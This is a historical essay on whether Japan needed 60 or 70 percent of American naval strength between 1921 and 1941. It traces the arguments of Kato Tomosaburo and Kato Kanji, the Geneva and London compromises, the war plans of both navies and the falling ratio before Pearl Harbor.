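Admiral Saito Makoto, who led the Japanese delegation at Geneva in 1927, reasoned much as Kato had. He told his naval staff that preparedness meant gradually building up Japan's economic and industrial power while winning the respect of other countries. Asada recounts in Goldstein and Maurer that Saito and his fellow delegate treated 70 percent as a starting point for negotiation, not as a strict requirement of national defence. In July they provisionally agreed with the British on 65 percent for cruisers and destroyers, which, with equality in submarines, would have given Japan 68.7 percent of the total. Their naval adviser, Vice-Admiral Kobayashi, advised Tokyo that such a treaty would not harm Japan's defence and that a breakdown would speed up the naval race. The navy ministry rejected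 the plan, but some senior Japanese officers evidently thought Japan could be safe with slightly less than 70 percent.

Kato Tomosaburo's argument does not support any particular ratio. If industry decides a long war, Japan would lose with 50, 60 or 70 percent. The argument can show that ten more points are not worth a building race, but not how low a ratio Japan could safely accept. For that, he had to rely on geography, and he cared a great deal about the freeze on American bases. His argument also assumes that diplomacy could prevent the war. Kato Kanji thought war was coming regardless, so to him America's industrial power was a reason to have more ships at the start.

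### Holding the Americans to ten

Two months after the Geneva conference failed, the navy minister, Okada Keisuke, ordered a study to guide Japan's policy at the next conference. Vice-Admiral Nomura Kichisaburo, who had been Kato Tomosaburo's aide in Washington, chaired the committee. Its report of September 1928, which Asada describes in Goldstein and Maurer, was strictly confidential, so it was not meant to sell the Washington treaty to the public. The committee judged the treaty "on the whole advantageous" to Japan, financially and strategically. The members reasoned that Japan was so much weaker than the United States and Britain in national strength that it gained by keeping them "tied down" to 10:10:6, even though its own share was the smallest.

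This argument compares 60 percent with the ratio Japan could expect if nobody had a limit. Suppose that there had been no treaty and that Japan had built up to 367,500 tons of capital ships, which is 70 percent of the American treaty allowance. To bring Japan back down to 60 percent, the Americans would have needed

367,500 / 0.6 = 612,500 tons,

or 87,500 tons more than the treaty allowed them. That is two and a half ships of the maximum size. In November 1921 they had 15 capital ships under construction. Japan could have strained its budget to gain the extra ten points, and the Americans could have cancelled them with a fraction of the ships they were already building.

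The Nomura Committee applied this reasoning only to capital ships. For cruisers, destroyers and submarines, its members considered 70 percent "absolutely necessary" to Japan's defence. They explained that Japan had accepted 60 percent in capital ships in return for the freeze on bases, and had never abandoned 70 percent as its general requirement. Their view is therefore good evidence that limiting a richer rival was valuable, but not that 60 percent was enough in every class of ship.

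They were also judging the United States by what it could build, but a rich country may choose to pay for much less than it can build. Smaller warships had no limits during the 1920s, and the Americans built so few of them that Japan rose well above 60 percent. By 1930, Kato Kanji put Japan's existing strength at 74 percent of the American total in these vessels, and at more than 80 percent in heavy cruisers. Adams more or less conceded the point in his testimony to the U.S. Senate, saying that the Americans had needed to ask Japan to stop building so that the United States could build up to a ratio of 10:7.

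If the Americans had neglected battleships as they neglected cruisers in the 1920s, the treaty would have restrained only Japan. But Japan could not count on that. Building cruisers had been safe for Japan only while Congress had no interest in them, and by 1930 Congress had voted for a programme that would have given the American navy 23 heavy cruisers. A limit protects the poorer country against such a change of mind. It was worth more to Japan in 1921, when the American ships were already under construction, than it would have been in a year when Congress refused to build.

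### What Japan's safety cost the Americans

An obvious objection to calling 60 percent purely defensive is that a Japan able to keep the American fleet out of its home waters could probably also keep it from reaching the Philippines, which belonged to the United States. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) describes the general problem, in which the means by which one state makes itself safer also make other states less safe, even if nobody wants to attack. He gives the example of the British prime minister Ramsay MacDonald, who assured the Japanese during the interwar naval talks that "nobody wanted Japan to be insecure". In Jervis's view, the problem was the effect of British policy rather than what the British wanted.

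The security dilemma is less severe when defending is easier than attacking. Each state can then protect itself with a force too small to conquer the other. If the defence is much stronger, Jervis argues, a state can even be content with forces much smaller than its rival's. This is the general case for sufficiency, and Japan and the United States look at first like a good example, since an ocean separated them.

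Jervis, drawing on the naval historian Braisted, writes that after the United States conquered the Philippines, neither it nor Japan could protect its territory by military means without compromising the other's defences. The American fleet would have had to cross the Pacific even to defend the islands. In a war over Manila, Japan would have had the advantage of fighting close to home, whichever side had started the war.

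Suppose the American fleet keeps a fraction *a* of its strength in the western Pacific, and the Japanese fleet is a fraction *j* of the whole American fleet. Japan is at least as strong there if *j* ≥ *a*, so both sides can meet that standard only when *j* = *a*, and then each faces an even battle. If each wants a 10 percent margin, Japan needs *j* ≥ 1.1*a* and the United States needs *a* ≥ 1.1*j*, and no ratio satisfies both.

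This treats Tokyo and Manila as if they were the same place. Separating them helps only a little. If a fleet loses 10 percent of its original strength every 1,000 miles, Japan would need a smaller fleet to match the Americans off Manila than off Tokyo, so it could contest the Philippines before it was secure at home. If the fleet instead loses 10 percent of its remaining strength every 1,000 miles, each country could at least match the other near its own territory, but only with a ratio between 70 and 73 percent. The rule is far too rough for anyone to have used it to aim for such a narrow range.

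This explains why American officers could call 60 percent generous while many Japanese officers called it dangerous, even though they may have been looking at the same odds. An even battle in the western Pacific would worry both a Japanese officer who had to defend Japan and an American officer who had to relieve Manila. As Jervis observes, states usually calculate conservatively, so both would want the ratio moved in their own favour. Rear Admiral Samuel Robison told the U.S. Senate committee that the concessions in the London treaty meant the Americans held the Philippines "on sufferance".

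The objection shows that the Americans gave up some of their own safety for Japan's, not that Japan was unsafe with 60 percent. The American government was more willing to do this than its navy was. Losing the Philippines would have been a serious defeat for the United States, but a hostile fleet off Tokyo would have threatened Japan itself. A settlement that favored Japan in those waters could therefore be reasonable, as long as Japan used its strength only to protect itself.

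Both sides thought the Japanese navy's purpose was broader than defending Japan. Jervis points out that the better Japan could protect itself, the more easily it could resist American threats of war over China. According to Asada's account in Goldstein and Maurer, the Nomura Committee wanted the navy to be a "silent power" that would deter the United States from obstructing Japanese policy in China, though its members expected that policy to be peaceful. Rear Admiral William Standley, a former director of war plans, told the senators that if the Japanese navy grew at the expense of the American navy, American influence in the Far East would gradually disappear.

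## The case that 70 percent was the least Japan could accept

The Japanese navy had settled on 70 percent by 1907, 14 years before Hughes proposed 60 percent in Washington, so the demand did not originate as a response to the American offer. *The Road to the Washington Conference* lists the ratio as one of the main pillars of Japanese naval policy before 1921, along with the eight-eight fleet and the choice of a primary enemy. After losing the argument over capital ships in Washington, the naval staff demanded the same ratio for cruisers, destroyers and submarines at Geneva in 1927 and in London in 1930.

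### Where the figure came from

In 1907 Japan's highest council of state approved an Imperial National Defence Policy. According to a book review from the Japan Society, the policy set out the need for a fleet 70 percent as strong as the American one. Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer says only that the navy had formed this view by 1907.

The policy also treated the United States as the navy's "hypothetical enemy", but this did not mean that the admirals expected a war. Asada draws on a 1908 treatise by the strategist Sato Tetsutaro, who used the term for whichever power could bring the greatest force against Japan, friendly or not. Asada sees the United States of 1907 as little more than a "budgetary enemy", a convenient reason to ask for money. A ratio suited that purpose because the navy could ask for seven ships whenever the Americans built ten, so the figure may have owed something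 to the budget as well as to strategy. But by 1918 the two countries had quarrelled over China, Siberia and the anti-Japanese movement in California, and a growing number of Japanese officers thought a war was likely.

The idea that a smaller fleet could win by first wearing down its enemy came from the Naval Staff College in Tokyo, where Sato taught with Akiyama Saneyuki and the torpedo expert Suzuki Kantaro. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Akiyama Saneyuki and Japanese Naval Doctrine*, Akiyama's plan for the 1905 battle against the Russians had seven stages. Torpedo craft would attack in the first two, the main fleets would meet in the third, and light forces would attack again by night. Mines outside Vladivostok would catch the survivors. Togo did not carry out the first two stages, but he won so completely in the next two that he did not need the rest. The plan became the navy's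 model for a war against the United States, although the battle had not tested the opening attacks meant to weaken the enemy.

This doctrine explains how a smaller fleet might win. The navy based the 70 percent figure on a separate assumption, that an attacker needed to be 50 percent stronger than the defender. War games and manoeuvres then reinforced the figure until it became, as Asada puts it, an obsession.

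The navy's arms limitation committee confirmed the demand for 70 percent in July 1921. When Kato Tomosaburo gave it up in Washington, Kato Kanji tried to bypass him by having a telegraph officer send the Naval General Staff a dissent that Kanji's confidant, Captain Suetsugu Nobumasa, had drafted. But Tomosaburo already had the approval of the government and of Fleet Admiral Togo. On the day Japan accepted 60 percent, people saw Kanji shouting, with tears in his eyes, that for him the war with America had started.

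### Too weak to attack, strong enough to defend

The naval staff said it wanted "a strength insufficient to attack and adequate for defense". Under the three-to-two rule, Japan would have needed 150 percent of American strength to attack across the Pacific, and at 70 percent it would have had less than half of that. The Americans would have had 143 percent of Japanese strength, slightly less than the 150 percent they needed to attack Japan. If the rule was right, neither country could safely attack the other, and the Americans had no reason to see 70 percent as a threat.

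Kato Kanji, chief of the Naval General Staff, made this case publicly on 18 February 1930, during the London conference. In an interview published in the Evening Post's *Japan's Main Claim* (1930), he said he was speaking as a sailor, not a diplomat. He argued that an attack required superior force, so a country that asked for 30 percent less than America could not be planning one. He said the American offer of 60 percent was inadequate for Japan's safety, and that even a little more would not be enough.

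Kanji's argument works for an attack on Hawaii or California, but not for one on the Philippines, where the Americans kept only a small part of their fleet. The Japanese war plan began with an attack there. An American officer could therefore accept every step of Kanji's reasoning and still think that 70 percent threatened American territory.

Kanji also argued from American industrial strength. He agreed with Kato Tomosaburo that the United States was far richer, but he drew the opposite conclusion. The Americans could turn their wealth into warships once a war began, so in peacetime they needed no more ships than a poorer country did. Japan could not build as fast, so it needed its ships when the war started. On this view, even equal peacetime fleets would have favored the United States, because treaty ratios left out its greater capacity to build ships.

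The industrial argument is a good reason for Japan to want more than 60 percent, but it doesn't establish how much more. The more the United States could build, the larger the Japanese fleet would have to be on the first day of a war, so the same reasoning could support 80 percent or parity. The figure near 70 came only from the assumption about how large a margin an attacker needed.

Kanji also concluded from the First World War that Japan had to force a decisive battle early. Otherwise, it would face a long war of economic attrition, which would favor the Americans. The defence policy of 1918 nevertheless called for preparing for a long war. The planners thus expected the kind of war they thought Japan would lose, and a larger fleet at the outset was their best hope of avoiding it.

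### The plan for the war

Japan would start by capturing the American base in Luzon. Most of the naval staff believed this would anger the American public so much that the government would have to send its main fleet at once to relieve Manila. According to Goldstein and Maurer, the annual plan for 1926 put the main battle about 45 days after the outbreak of war. If that estimate was right, the Americans would have no time to build more battleships before the battle, and the two fleets would meet in roughly their peacetime proportions, apart from any American losses on the way. This is probably the strongest reason for caring about ten points of peacetime strength.

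The staff expected the Americans to come from Pearl Harbor by way of the Gilbert Islands and Guam, seizing the Japanese-held Marshall and Caroline Islands as they went. Between 1923 and 1925 Suetsugu, now a rear admiral in command of the First Submarine Squadron, worked out how large, fast submarines could repeatedly attack the American fleet along this route. The staff later gave the same task to heavy cruisers, ships of up to 10,000 tons with eight-inch guns. The Japanese battleships would then fight the remaining American ships.

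Under this plan, the ratio determined how much damage the submarines and cruisers had to do before the battle. If they could disable three of every ten American capital ships, a Japanese fleet of seven would meet an equal force. A fleet of six would need them to disable four, a third more. So once Japan had accepted 60 percent in capital ships, it had a stronger case for 70 percent in smaller ships. Kanji made this point in March 1930, when he warned that with too few heavy cruisers Japan could not make up for its weakness in battleships.

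The plan called for a final battle of annihilation, which Akiyama might not have expected. *Influence of Alfred Thayer Mahan* (2020) counts him, Sato and Kato Kanji among the Japanese thinkers whom the American naval theorist influenced most. But according to the U.S. Naval Institute, Akiyama found Mahan's idea of "command of the sea" vague when applied to the Pacific. A navy could gain it only by completely destroying the other fleet, and he thought neither navy was likely to do that.

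Some Japanese officers doubted that the Americans would hurry to Manila. They thought the United States might keep its main fleet at home until it had overwhelming strength and enough supply ships. In that case, Asada writes, Japan's efforts to keep up the ratio would "come to naught". The objection is serious. Even if Japan chose when the war began, it could not make the American fleet arrive 45 days later, and the case for 70 percent assumed a battle before American shipyards could change the odds.

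In 1925 Admiral Coontz, by then commander-in-chief of the United States Fleet, took 56 ships, including 12 battleships, on a cruise to Australia and New Zealand. Kanji and his subordinates saw it as a dress rehearsal for an offensive. The cruise showed that a large American force could cross the Pacific in peacetime and unopposed. When Kanji took command of the Combined Fleet in December 1926, he tried to make up for its shortage of ships with relentless night exercises. On a moonless night in August 1927, a double collision involving four cruisers caused 120 casualties. Kanji told his commanders that they must devote themselves even more to such drills.

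### Geneva and the 65 percent compromise

At Geneva in 1927 the Americans proposed extending the Washington ratio to auxiliary vessels. At the top of the tonnage ranges given in Papers Past's *Specific Proposals*, Japan would have had 60 percent of America's tonnage in both cruisers (180,000 to 300,000) and submarines (54,000 to 90,000). Admiral Saito, the chief Japanese delegate, told his American counterpart that Japan could accept this ratio only for capital ships, according to the report from Geneva in Papers Past's *Disputed Points*.

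Japan proposed instead to base the limits on each navy's existing and authorized ships. Hughes had used a similar method in 1921, when it suited the United States. In auxiliary vessels the method now favored Japan, which would have received a little more than 70 percent of the American total and about 65 percent of the British.

The compromise that Saito provisionally accepted in July gave Japan 65 percent in surface vessels and parity in submarines, at 60,000 tons. How this comes to nearly 70 percent overall is easy to check. If the stronger navy had 500,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, which was within the range the Americans had proposed, the Japanese percentage would be

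(0.65 × 500,000 + 60,000) / (500,000 + 60,000) = 385,000 / 560,000 = 68.75 percent.

Seventy percent of the same total is 392,000 tons. The compromise was therefore only 7,000 tons short, less than one heavy cruiser.

Saito and his fellow delegate, Ishii, treated 70 percent as a bargaining position and thought the compromise was close enough. Most of all, they wanted an agreement that replaced the 60 percent ratio, even if the new figure was only 62 or 63. But Osumi Mineo, the naval vice-minister in Tokyo, told them to withdraw the compromise and warned that the dispute might end by forcing Japan "to resolve to fight to the death".

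A better argument against the compromise than Osumi's was that it made up for missing surface ships with submarines, which did a different job. In cruisers and destroyers alone, the difference between 65 and 70 percent was 25,000 tons, or two and a half heavy cruisers. But judging by his telegrams, Osumi's main concern was that the navy had wanted 70 percent for a long time, and that giving it up would damage morale and anger the public. These are political reasons, and they would have applied to any figure the navy had demanded for 20 years.

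On 24 July the delegates tried once more, suggesting that Tokyo settle for 63 percent because they expected the Americans to insist on 60 or 63. Osumi refused. There were public signs that Japan might have done better. A British expert claimed in Papers Past's *Limiting Arms* that the Americans had committed themselves to 12:12:8 in 10,000-ton cruisers, which would have given Japan two-thirds, exactly what the three-to-two rule required. But the conference collapsed over the American quarrel with the British about cruisers before the Americans had openly discussed the ratio with the Japanese.

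### London and the three principles

The navy prepared more carefully for the next conference. In June 1929 it got the cabinet to approve three principles: 70 percent of the American tonnage in auxiliary vessels overall, 70 percent in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. The cabinet of Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi adopted the same demands on 26 November, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. A week earlier, Kanji had told Hamaguchi that 70 percent was "the rock-bottom ratio" and that Japan should go without a treaty rather than accept less. Japan also asked the Americans and British to agree to the ratio in advance, but Papers Past's *World Navies* reported in December that they had refused.

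The head of the delegation, the former prime minister Wakatsuki Reijiro, disagreed with Kanji. He thought Japan could not afford a naval race and was ready to settle for perhaps 65 or 67 percent. Most of the naval advisers were much less flexible. When a finance ministry official raised the cost of warships, Rear Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku threatened to hit the official if he said another word.

On 13 March 1930 the Japanese ambassador in London, Matsudaira Tsuneo, and the American senator David Reed reached a compromise whose terms the treaty followed. The table compares those terms with the three principles, using the cruiser tonnages from EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*.

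| Class | Japanese demand, 1929 | London treaty, 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| All auxiliary vessels | 70% | 69.75% |
| Heavy cruisers | 70% | 60% (108,400 tons to 180,000) |
| Light cruisers | No separate demand | 70% (100,450 tons to 143,500) |
| Submarines | 78,000 tons | 52,700 tons, equal to the United States |

The Americans also promised not to complete three of their heavy cruisers before the treaty expired in 1936. If each was 10,000 tons, the United States would have 150,000 tons in service until then, and Japan's 108,400 tons would be about 72 percent of that. Wakatsuki concluded that Japan had obtained the substance of all three demands. This was a fair claim about the overall ratio, and about heavy cruisers until 1936.

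Vice-Admiral Sakonji Seizo, the chief naval adviser, supported arms limitation in general but objected that the overall 70 percent was a mere token and the least important of the demands. Tons of destroyers, submarines and cruisers counted equally toward the total, but each class had a particular task in the war plan. After 1936 the Americans could complete all 18 heavy cruisers, which would return Japan to 60 percent in the ships the staff valued most after battleships.

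The Tokyo newspapers welcomed the American terms, according to Papers Past's *Tokio Public Opinion Acclaims Naval Accord*, while the naval chiefs repeated that 70 percent in large cruisers was the absolute minimum. On 19 March Kanji argued against the compromise to Hamaguchi for more than an hour. *The Ambassador in Japan (Castle) to the Acting Secretary of State* relayed a Tokyo newspaper's report that he acknowledged the two sides virtually agreed on the overall ratio. He objected to the 60 percent in heavy cruisers and to the ban on building new submarines before 1936. He argued that Japan had already given up parity and accepted 70 percent, the minimum compatible with its security, so the Americans should make the next concession. Togo, who had approved 60 percent in capital ships in 1921, now said he would rather break up the conference than yield. Hamaguchi accepted the compromise anyway,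 and Japan signed the treaty on 22 April.

### Why submarines were different

Japan got parity in submarines, which was far more than 70 percent. Far Outliers' *Effects of Arms Control on Japan, 1930* (2016) explains that this still disappointed the navy, because Japan had 77,900 tons of submarines and the treaty allowed only 52,700. In Asada's account, Japan would reach 78,000 tons only when it finished its building programme at the end of fiscal 1931. Either way, Japan had to give up about a third of the tonnage it wanted, and the equal limit on the Americans did not compensate for that loss.

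The staff measured its needs differently for heavy cruisers and submarines. A heavy cruiser might have to fight enemy heavy cruisers, so the number Japan needed depended on how many the Americans had. Submarines were meant to find and attack the enemy's main fleet, not other submarines, so they had to cover a certain area of ocean and carry enough torpedoes to do serious damage. The navy therefore asked for an absolute submarine tonnage, regardless of what the Americans built.

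Suppose, for illustration, that each submarine displaces 1,500 tons, a third of the boats are on patrol at any time, and each boat on patrol can watch 30 miles of a line across the enemy's route. With 78,000 tons, Japan has 52 boats and can watch 520 miles. With 52,700 tons, it has 35 boats and can watch about 350 miles, even if the United States scraps all its own submarines.

Kanji told Hamaguchi that the smaller force would impede the capture of the Philippines and cripple both Japan's patrols as far as Hawaiian waters and its attacks on the American fleet during the crossing. Patrolling off the enemy's main base was consistent with Japan's plan for home defence, because the earlier Japan found the fleet, the more often its submarines could attack it.

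The requirement depended partly on American strength. If the Americans had doubled their battle fleet, Japanese submarines would have had twice as many battleships to disable, and more destroyers protecting the fleet would have made each attack harder. A fixed tonnage made sense partly because the Washington treaty had already fixed the number of main targets. The 78,000 tons also matched the building programme exactly. The staff may have worked out how many submarines the plan required and then built them, but it may equally have chosen the figure to justify the submarines it was already going to have.

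Still, an absolute requirement is closer to the ordinary idea of "enough" than a ratio is. Once Japan had enough submarines for its patrol lines, it would not have needed more just because the Americans built some, whereas each new American heavy cruiser increased Japan's cruiser requirement by seven-tenths of a ship.

### Kato Kanji's other figures

Kanji called 70 percent the minimum in 1930, but he had not always considered it the right figure. At the Washington Conference he claimed a right to parity. In May 1925 a study by the navy's committee on arms limitation, which reflected his thinking, recommended that Japan open the next conference by proposing parity and then settle for 80 percent. Other officers rejected this and kept to 70. By about 1928, according to Goldstein and Maurer, he had decided that "even the 70 per cent ratio was insufficient".

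He changed his mind partly because of the new heavy cruisers. He also admitted having relied too much on "intangible forces", meaning hard training. The Operations Division of his staff set out the technical case in December 1929. Heavy cruisers were fast and had a very long range, and their eight-inch guns had twice the firepower of six-inch guns. They could link previously isolated American outposts, from Guam and the Philippines to Hawaii, Samoa and the Aleutians. The division concluded that the Pacific had been "seemingly reduced to an American lake" and that Japan was rapidly losing the advantage of its geography.

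If this was true, the 70 percent figure no longer held. It assumed that an attacker needed a 50 percent margin, and an attacker that lost less strength on the way would need a smaller one. If the margin fell to 25 percent, Japan would need 80 percent. So Kanji could have raised his figure for sound military reasons. But by the same argument, no ratio could remain sufficient for long, because each improvement in range or supply would change it. The 70 percent he demanded in London was also too low by his own reasoning. He was presenting it as a strict minimum although he had stopped believing in it, perhaps because the rest of the navy would unite behind it.

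Some of his arguments were about politics rather than distance or margins. On 5 February 1930, two weeks before the newspaper interview, he wrote to Admiral Abo, the senior naval adviser in London, that the real issue was no longer naval power but "our national prestige and credibility". He asked Abo for more telegrams about Anglo-American oppression, so that he could stir up the public and make the government take a harder line. He also told Hamaguchi that only Japan's armament and America's inability to attack kept the Americans from settling the China question by force.

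According to the newspaper that Castle relayed, Kanji ended his March meeting with Hamaguchi by proposing a political treaty to cover the Pacific and the two countries' relations over China, which the paper described as his final plan. If the report was accurate, even Kanji may have thought that the right political agreement could make a lower ratio tolerable, a view close to Kato Tomosaburo's. He may equally have hoped to delay a naval treaty he opposed. If he cared most about Japan's standing as a sovereign power, 70 percent would not have satisfied him for long either, and in 1934 the Japanese government demanded parity.

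## What became of both claims, 1930 to 1945

When the Japanese government demanded parity in 1934, no war had yet tested whether a ratio of 60 or 70 percent was enough. The Japanese and American navies kept planning for war with each other, and when Japan attacked in December 1941 it had about 70 percent of American naval strength, the ratio its naval staff had wanted since 1907. The prewar planning and the war itself are the best evidence on whether a threshold existed.

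### From 70 percent to parity

Papers Past's *No Ratios* reports a speech given in Philadelphia in November 1934 by the Japanese ambassador to the United States, Saito Hirosi (not the Admiral Saito of the Geneva conference). He said that Japan considered ratios inappropriate and wanted a "common upper limit", the same maximum for every navy. Japan would give notice to end the Washington treaty whatever happened in the preliminary talks in London.

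When Americans said that the existing ratio already made Japan equal in its home waters, Saito also objected that they always placed the battle on Japan's side of the ocean and never on America's. This was true, but the Japanese naval staff had previously offered Japan's weakness on the American side as a reassurance. A navy that only wants to defend its own coast does not need to be able to win off California, and in 1930 Kato Kanji had argued that a country asking for 70 percent could not be planning an attack.

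He made a better point when he said that nobody thought parity for Japan would endanger the United States or Britain themselves. He said they feared what Japan might do in China, and looked on Japan as "a spoiled child who may run amok". The three-to-two rule, under which an attacker needs a 50 percent margin, supports him about the homelands. Under that rule, neither Japan nor its opponent can attack the other at any Japanese ratio between 66.7 and 150 percent, and parity is well inside that range.

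Equal tonnage would have given Japan supremacy in the western Pacific, which is why the United States objected to it. If an American fleet with a strength of 10 lost a third of that strength on the way there, it would be down to 6.7, and a Japanese fleet of 10 would be 50 percent stronger. American admirals had told the Senate in 1930 that 5:3 was already equality in those waters. By November 1934 the American and British governments were drawing together to resist Japan's demand for parity.

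TIME magazine had made a similar point earlier in the 1930s about a plan that Vice-Admiral Nagano Osami took to the disarmament conference in Geneva. Nagano refused to discuss ratios. He wanted to abolish aircraft carriers and long-range submarines, and to shrink surface ships and their guns. TIME commented that Japan could then neither strike the West nor be struck by it, and would be "safe and supreme in the East". The plan would have deprived Japan of the submarines it needed to wear down an American fleet, but it would also have made it harder for that fleet to come.

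In March 1935 the journalist Gareth Jones (1935) asked the navy minister, Osumi Mineo, why Japan needed a navy as big as the American one when Admiral Suetsugu had reportedly told an Osaka newspaper that Japan was easy to defend and difficult to invade. Osumi, who as vice-minister had rejected the 65 percent compromise in 1927, replied that newspapers were liable to misquote people, and he declined to comment. Asked whether Japan could afford the ships, he said that "a minimum of defence power is something absolute". But a limit set to match the American and British fleets was not an absolute minimum, since it would rise and fall with them.

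He did give one military reason, that modern fleets had become more mobile. If an attacker loses less strength in crossing an ocean, the defender needs a higher ratio. But the defender needs full parity only if the attacker can cross without losing any strength, and nobody in either navy believed it could.

Zimm suggests two less public reasons for Japan to leave the treaties. In Japanese war games, the plan to wear down the American fleet kept failing, so a 60 percent ratio looked dangerous. Japan's new ships were also heavier than their official tonnage, which therefore understated its strength. He puts the *Nachi* class of cruisers at least 1,000 tons over the 10,000-ton limit, and more probably 3,000. The carriers *Soryu* and *Hiryu*, officially 10,500 tons each, exceeded 18,000.

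By Zimm's account, the American and Japanese fleets were close to 10:7 in total tonnage in 1936. Japan had thus roughly reached its naval staff's old figure by the time the treaties expired, partly because the United States had not built all the cruisers and destroyers it was entitled to.

### Why the Americans stopped planning to hurry

The case for 70 percent depended on the American fleet coming early, which was a reasonable guess in the mid-1920s. Braisted's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer describes Admiral Coontz's plan as commander of the United States Fleet, which was to assemble his battleships at Hawaii within ten days of the start of operations and sail directly for the Philippines. He assumed the islands could hold out for 60 days. The Japanese plan for 1926 put the main battle at about 45 days.

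Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the U.S. Assistant Secretary of the Navy, feared what the Japanese staff was counting on. He thought the Philippines would probably fall early and expected an "irresistible demand" from the public to rush the fleet to Asia, though the fleet lacked the floating dry dock it would need there.

American planners disagreed about the dash. The historian Edward Miller calls its supporters "thrusters" and their opponents "cautionaries". The table shows how the plans changed. The entry for 1934 comes from Zimm and the others come from Braisted.

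| Date | How the fleet was to advance |
|---|---|
| 1919–20 | Secure the eastern Pacific, capture the Marshalls and Carolines, then blockade Japan; Guam and the Philippines would fall in the meantime |
| September 1922 | Step by step across the central Pacific, as the safest course |
| 1923–24 | Hurry to Manila if the fleet's commander so decided |
| 1929 | Build up at Hawaii, then sail for Manila or another base once the President agreed |
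| From 1934 | Step by step, as the navy's settled strategy |
| 1938 | Defend the eastern Pacific, with little about going west of Hawaii |

One reason for caution was that war games simulating a direct move to the Philippines generally pointed to disaster. Another was that the fleet might find no usable base when it arrived. Exercises in the Philippines in 1925 and 1926 indicated that long-range Japanese guns could destroy the naval facilities in Manila Bay. In 1928 army officers there estimated that the forts at the entrance to the bay could hold for 90 days at most. Even if the forts kept the Japanese fleet out, the Americans would not have a safe harbour.

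In December 1926 the American army's planners also objected to the 1924 plan, complaining that it committed the country to sending its forces to the Far East at once but did not set out how those forces would then make Japan submit. The planners wanted time to mobilise.

Under the 1924 plan, the fleet would gather at Hawaii ten days after operations began. The 1929 plan allowed 60 days from mobilisation. The change was smaller than it looks because the 1924 plan assumed 40 days' notice before operations, and naval officers knew that the government was unlikely to let them move ships so openly before a war. The later stages would take much longer. In 1928 the planners estimated that they would capture Amami Oshima, an island from which they could closely blockade Japan, about 450 days after mobilisation. They did not want to risk their heaviest ships there until they had a large floating dry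 dock in the Philippines.

This raised the strength Japan needed. By the rule of thumb that a fleet loses 10 percent of its strength per 1,000 miles, a fleet defending Tokyo needed about 67 percent of the attacker's strength to equal one coming straight from Pearl Harbor. It would need 85 percent if the attacker had a full repair base 1,500 miles away, and 95 percent if the base was 500 miles away. Each base the Americans captured closer to Tokyo would therefore raise the ratio Japan needed, even if they built no more ships. They would need forces to capture and garrison the islands, but they would also be building ships during those 450 days.

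Some Japanese officers had seen in the 1920s that the Americans might wait until their strength was overwhelming. Suetsugu, who had devised the submarine campaign, expressed concern in a 1927 lecture at the Naval Staff College about whether the attrition plan could work as intended, according to *日本海軍における改革の継続性の阻害要因* (Iwamura 2019), a study of why the Japanese navy stopped reforming its doctrine.

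Leaving the treaties did not solve Japan's problem. One officer recalled that in the map exercises of the later 1930s, the Japanese side never won a victory large enough to decide a war. Iwamura also cites a claim that umpires skewed the results of a 1936 exercise, held before the emperor, so that the Japanese side would win. If the plan failed even without treaty limits, the ten points missing from Japan's ratio were probably not its main weakness.

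### The ratio in December 1941

ibiblio's *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, a chapter of a Japanese monograph on the war, sets out what the Japanese navy believed in late 1941. It put its strength at about 70 percent of the American navy's. Fourteen of its ships were obsolete, but it assumed that the Americans had many more useless vessels, so among ships fit for action it put the ratio at 10:7.5. These were Japanese estimates of a rival's fleet, and the second depended on a guess about its condition.

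The navy also estimated how long this would last. It gave no ratio for 1942.

| Year | Japanese naval strength as a percentage of American | Expected output of aircraft, Japanese navy | Expected output of aircraft, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1941 | 70–75% | – | – |
| 1942 | – | 4,000 | 47,900 |
| 1943 | About 50% at best | 8,000 | 85,000 |
| 1944 | 30% or less | 12,000 | Over 100,000 |

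The American aircraft figures include army planes, which could operate over the sea. The Japanese figures exclude army planes because the navy did not think Japanese army pilots and aircraft could do so.

The forecast for ships followed from what the two countries were already building. The Americans had more than 1.9 million tons of ships under construction or planned, and Japan had less than 320,000. Japan would add about 17 tons for every 100 the United States added, so a ratio of 70 percent had to fall. The navy thought Japan could build 300,000 tons a year at most. By Zimm's count, on 1 December 1941 the Americans had 82 surface warships under construction and the Japanese had 21. The figures were five and three for carriers, but 43 and nine for destroyers. Congress had authorised most of the American expansion since the summer of 1940.

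By a rough calculation, little time was left before the ratio fell below two-thirds, the threshold under the three-to-two rule. If it fell steadily from 70 percent at the end of 1941 to 50 percent at the end of 1943, it would have crossed that threshold after four months. If it started at 75 percent instead, it would have taken eight months.

### A threshold as a reason to strike

The navy minister, Shimada Shigetaro, told the government and the high command on 1 November that with the present ratio the navy had "a very good chance of victory" in the opening operations and in a battle with the American fleet. He had little confidence about a war that went into a third year. But if Japan kept negotiating and the talks failed, he said, it would have to fight later at a great disadvantage. Three days later Nagano, now chief of the Naval General Staff, said the chances were good provided the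 war began in early December, but admitted that Japan had "no sure way of bringing the enemy to his knees".

According to Iwamura, Nagano is said to have paid $300,000 for a stolen copy of the 1920 American study by Yarnell, Pye and Frost while he was naval attaché in Washington. The study put the superiority an attacker needed at very roughly 10 to 7, which corresponds to the 70 percent figure. At the imperial conference of 5 November 1941, Nagano told the emperor and his ministers that the ratio of American to Japanese strength was 10 to 7.5 and that Japan therefore had a prospect of success. That ratio gave the United States a margin of 33 percent, less than the roughly 43 percent an attacker needed by the study's estimate.

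The danger in this way of thinking can be shown with invented numbers. Suppose that a government gives itself a 50 percent chance of success if it fights now and a 10 percent chance if it waits, and that it would accept a negotiated settlement as a success. If *q* is the chance that the talks succeed, waiting is better only when

*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) > 0.5,

which means that *q* has to be more than 44 percent. If waiting would reduce the chance in war only to 40 percent, *q* has to be more than 17 percent. A government that believes its safety ends suddenly at some ratio therefore needs much more faith in diplomacy to keep talking. Shimada came close to this reasoning when he said that without confidence in the talks Japan had no alternative but to fight.

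Japan had other reasons for haste besides the falling ratio. On 5 November the army's chief of staff, Sugiyama Hajime, also mentioned the reinforcement of the Philippines, the weather, and the risk of having to fight in the north as well once spring came. And Japan was running short of oil. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japanese assets and in effect stopped oil sales.

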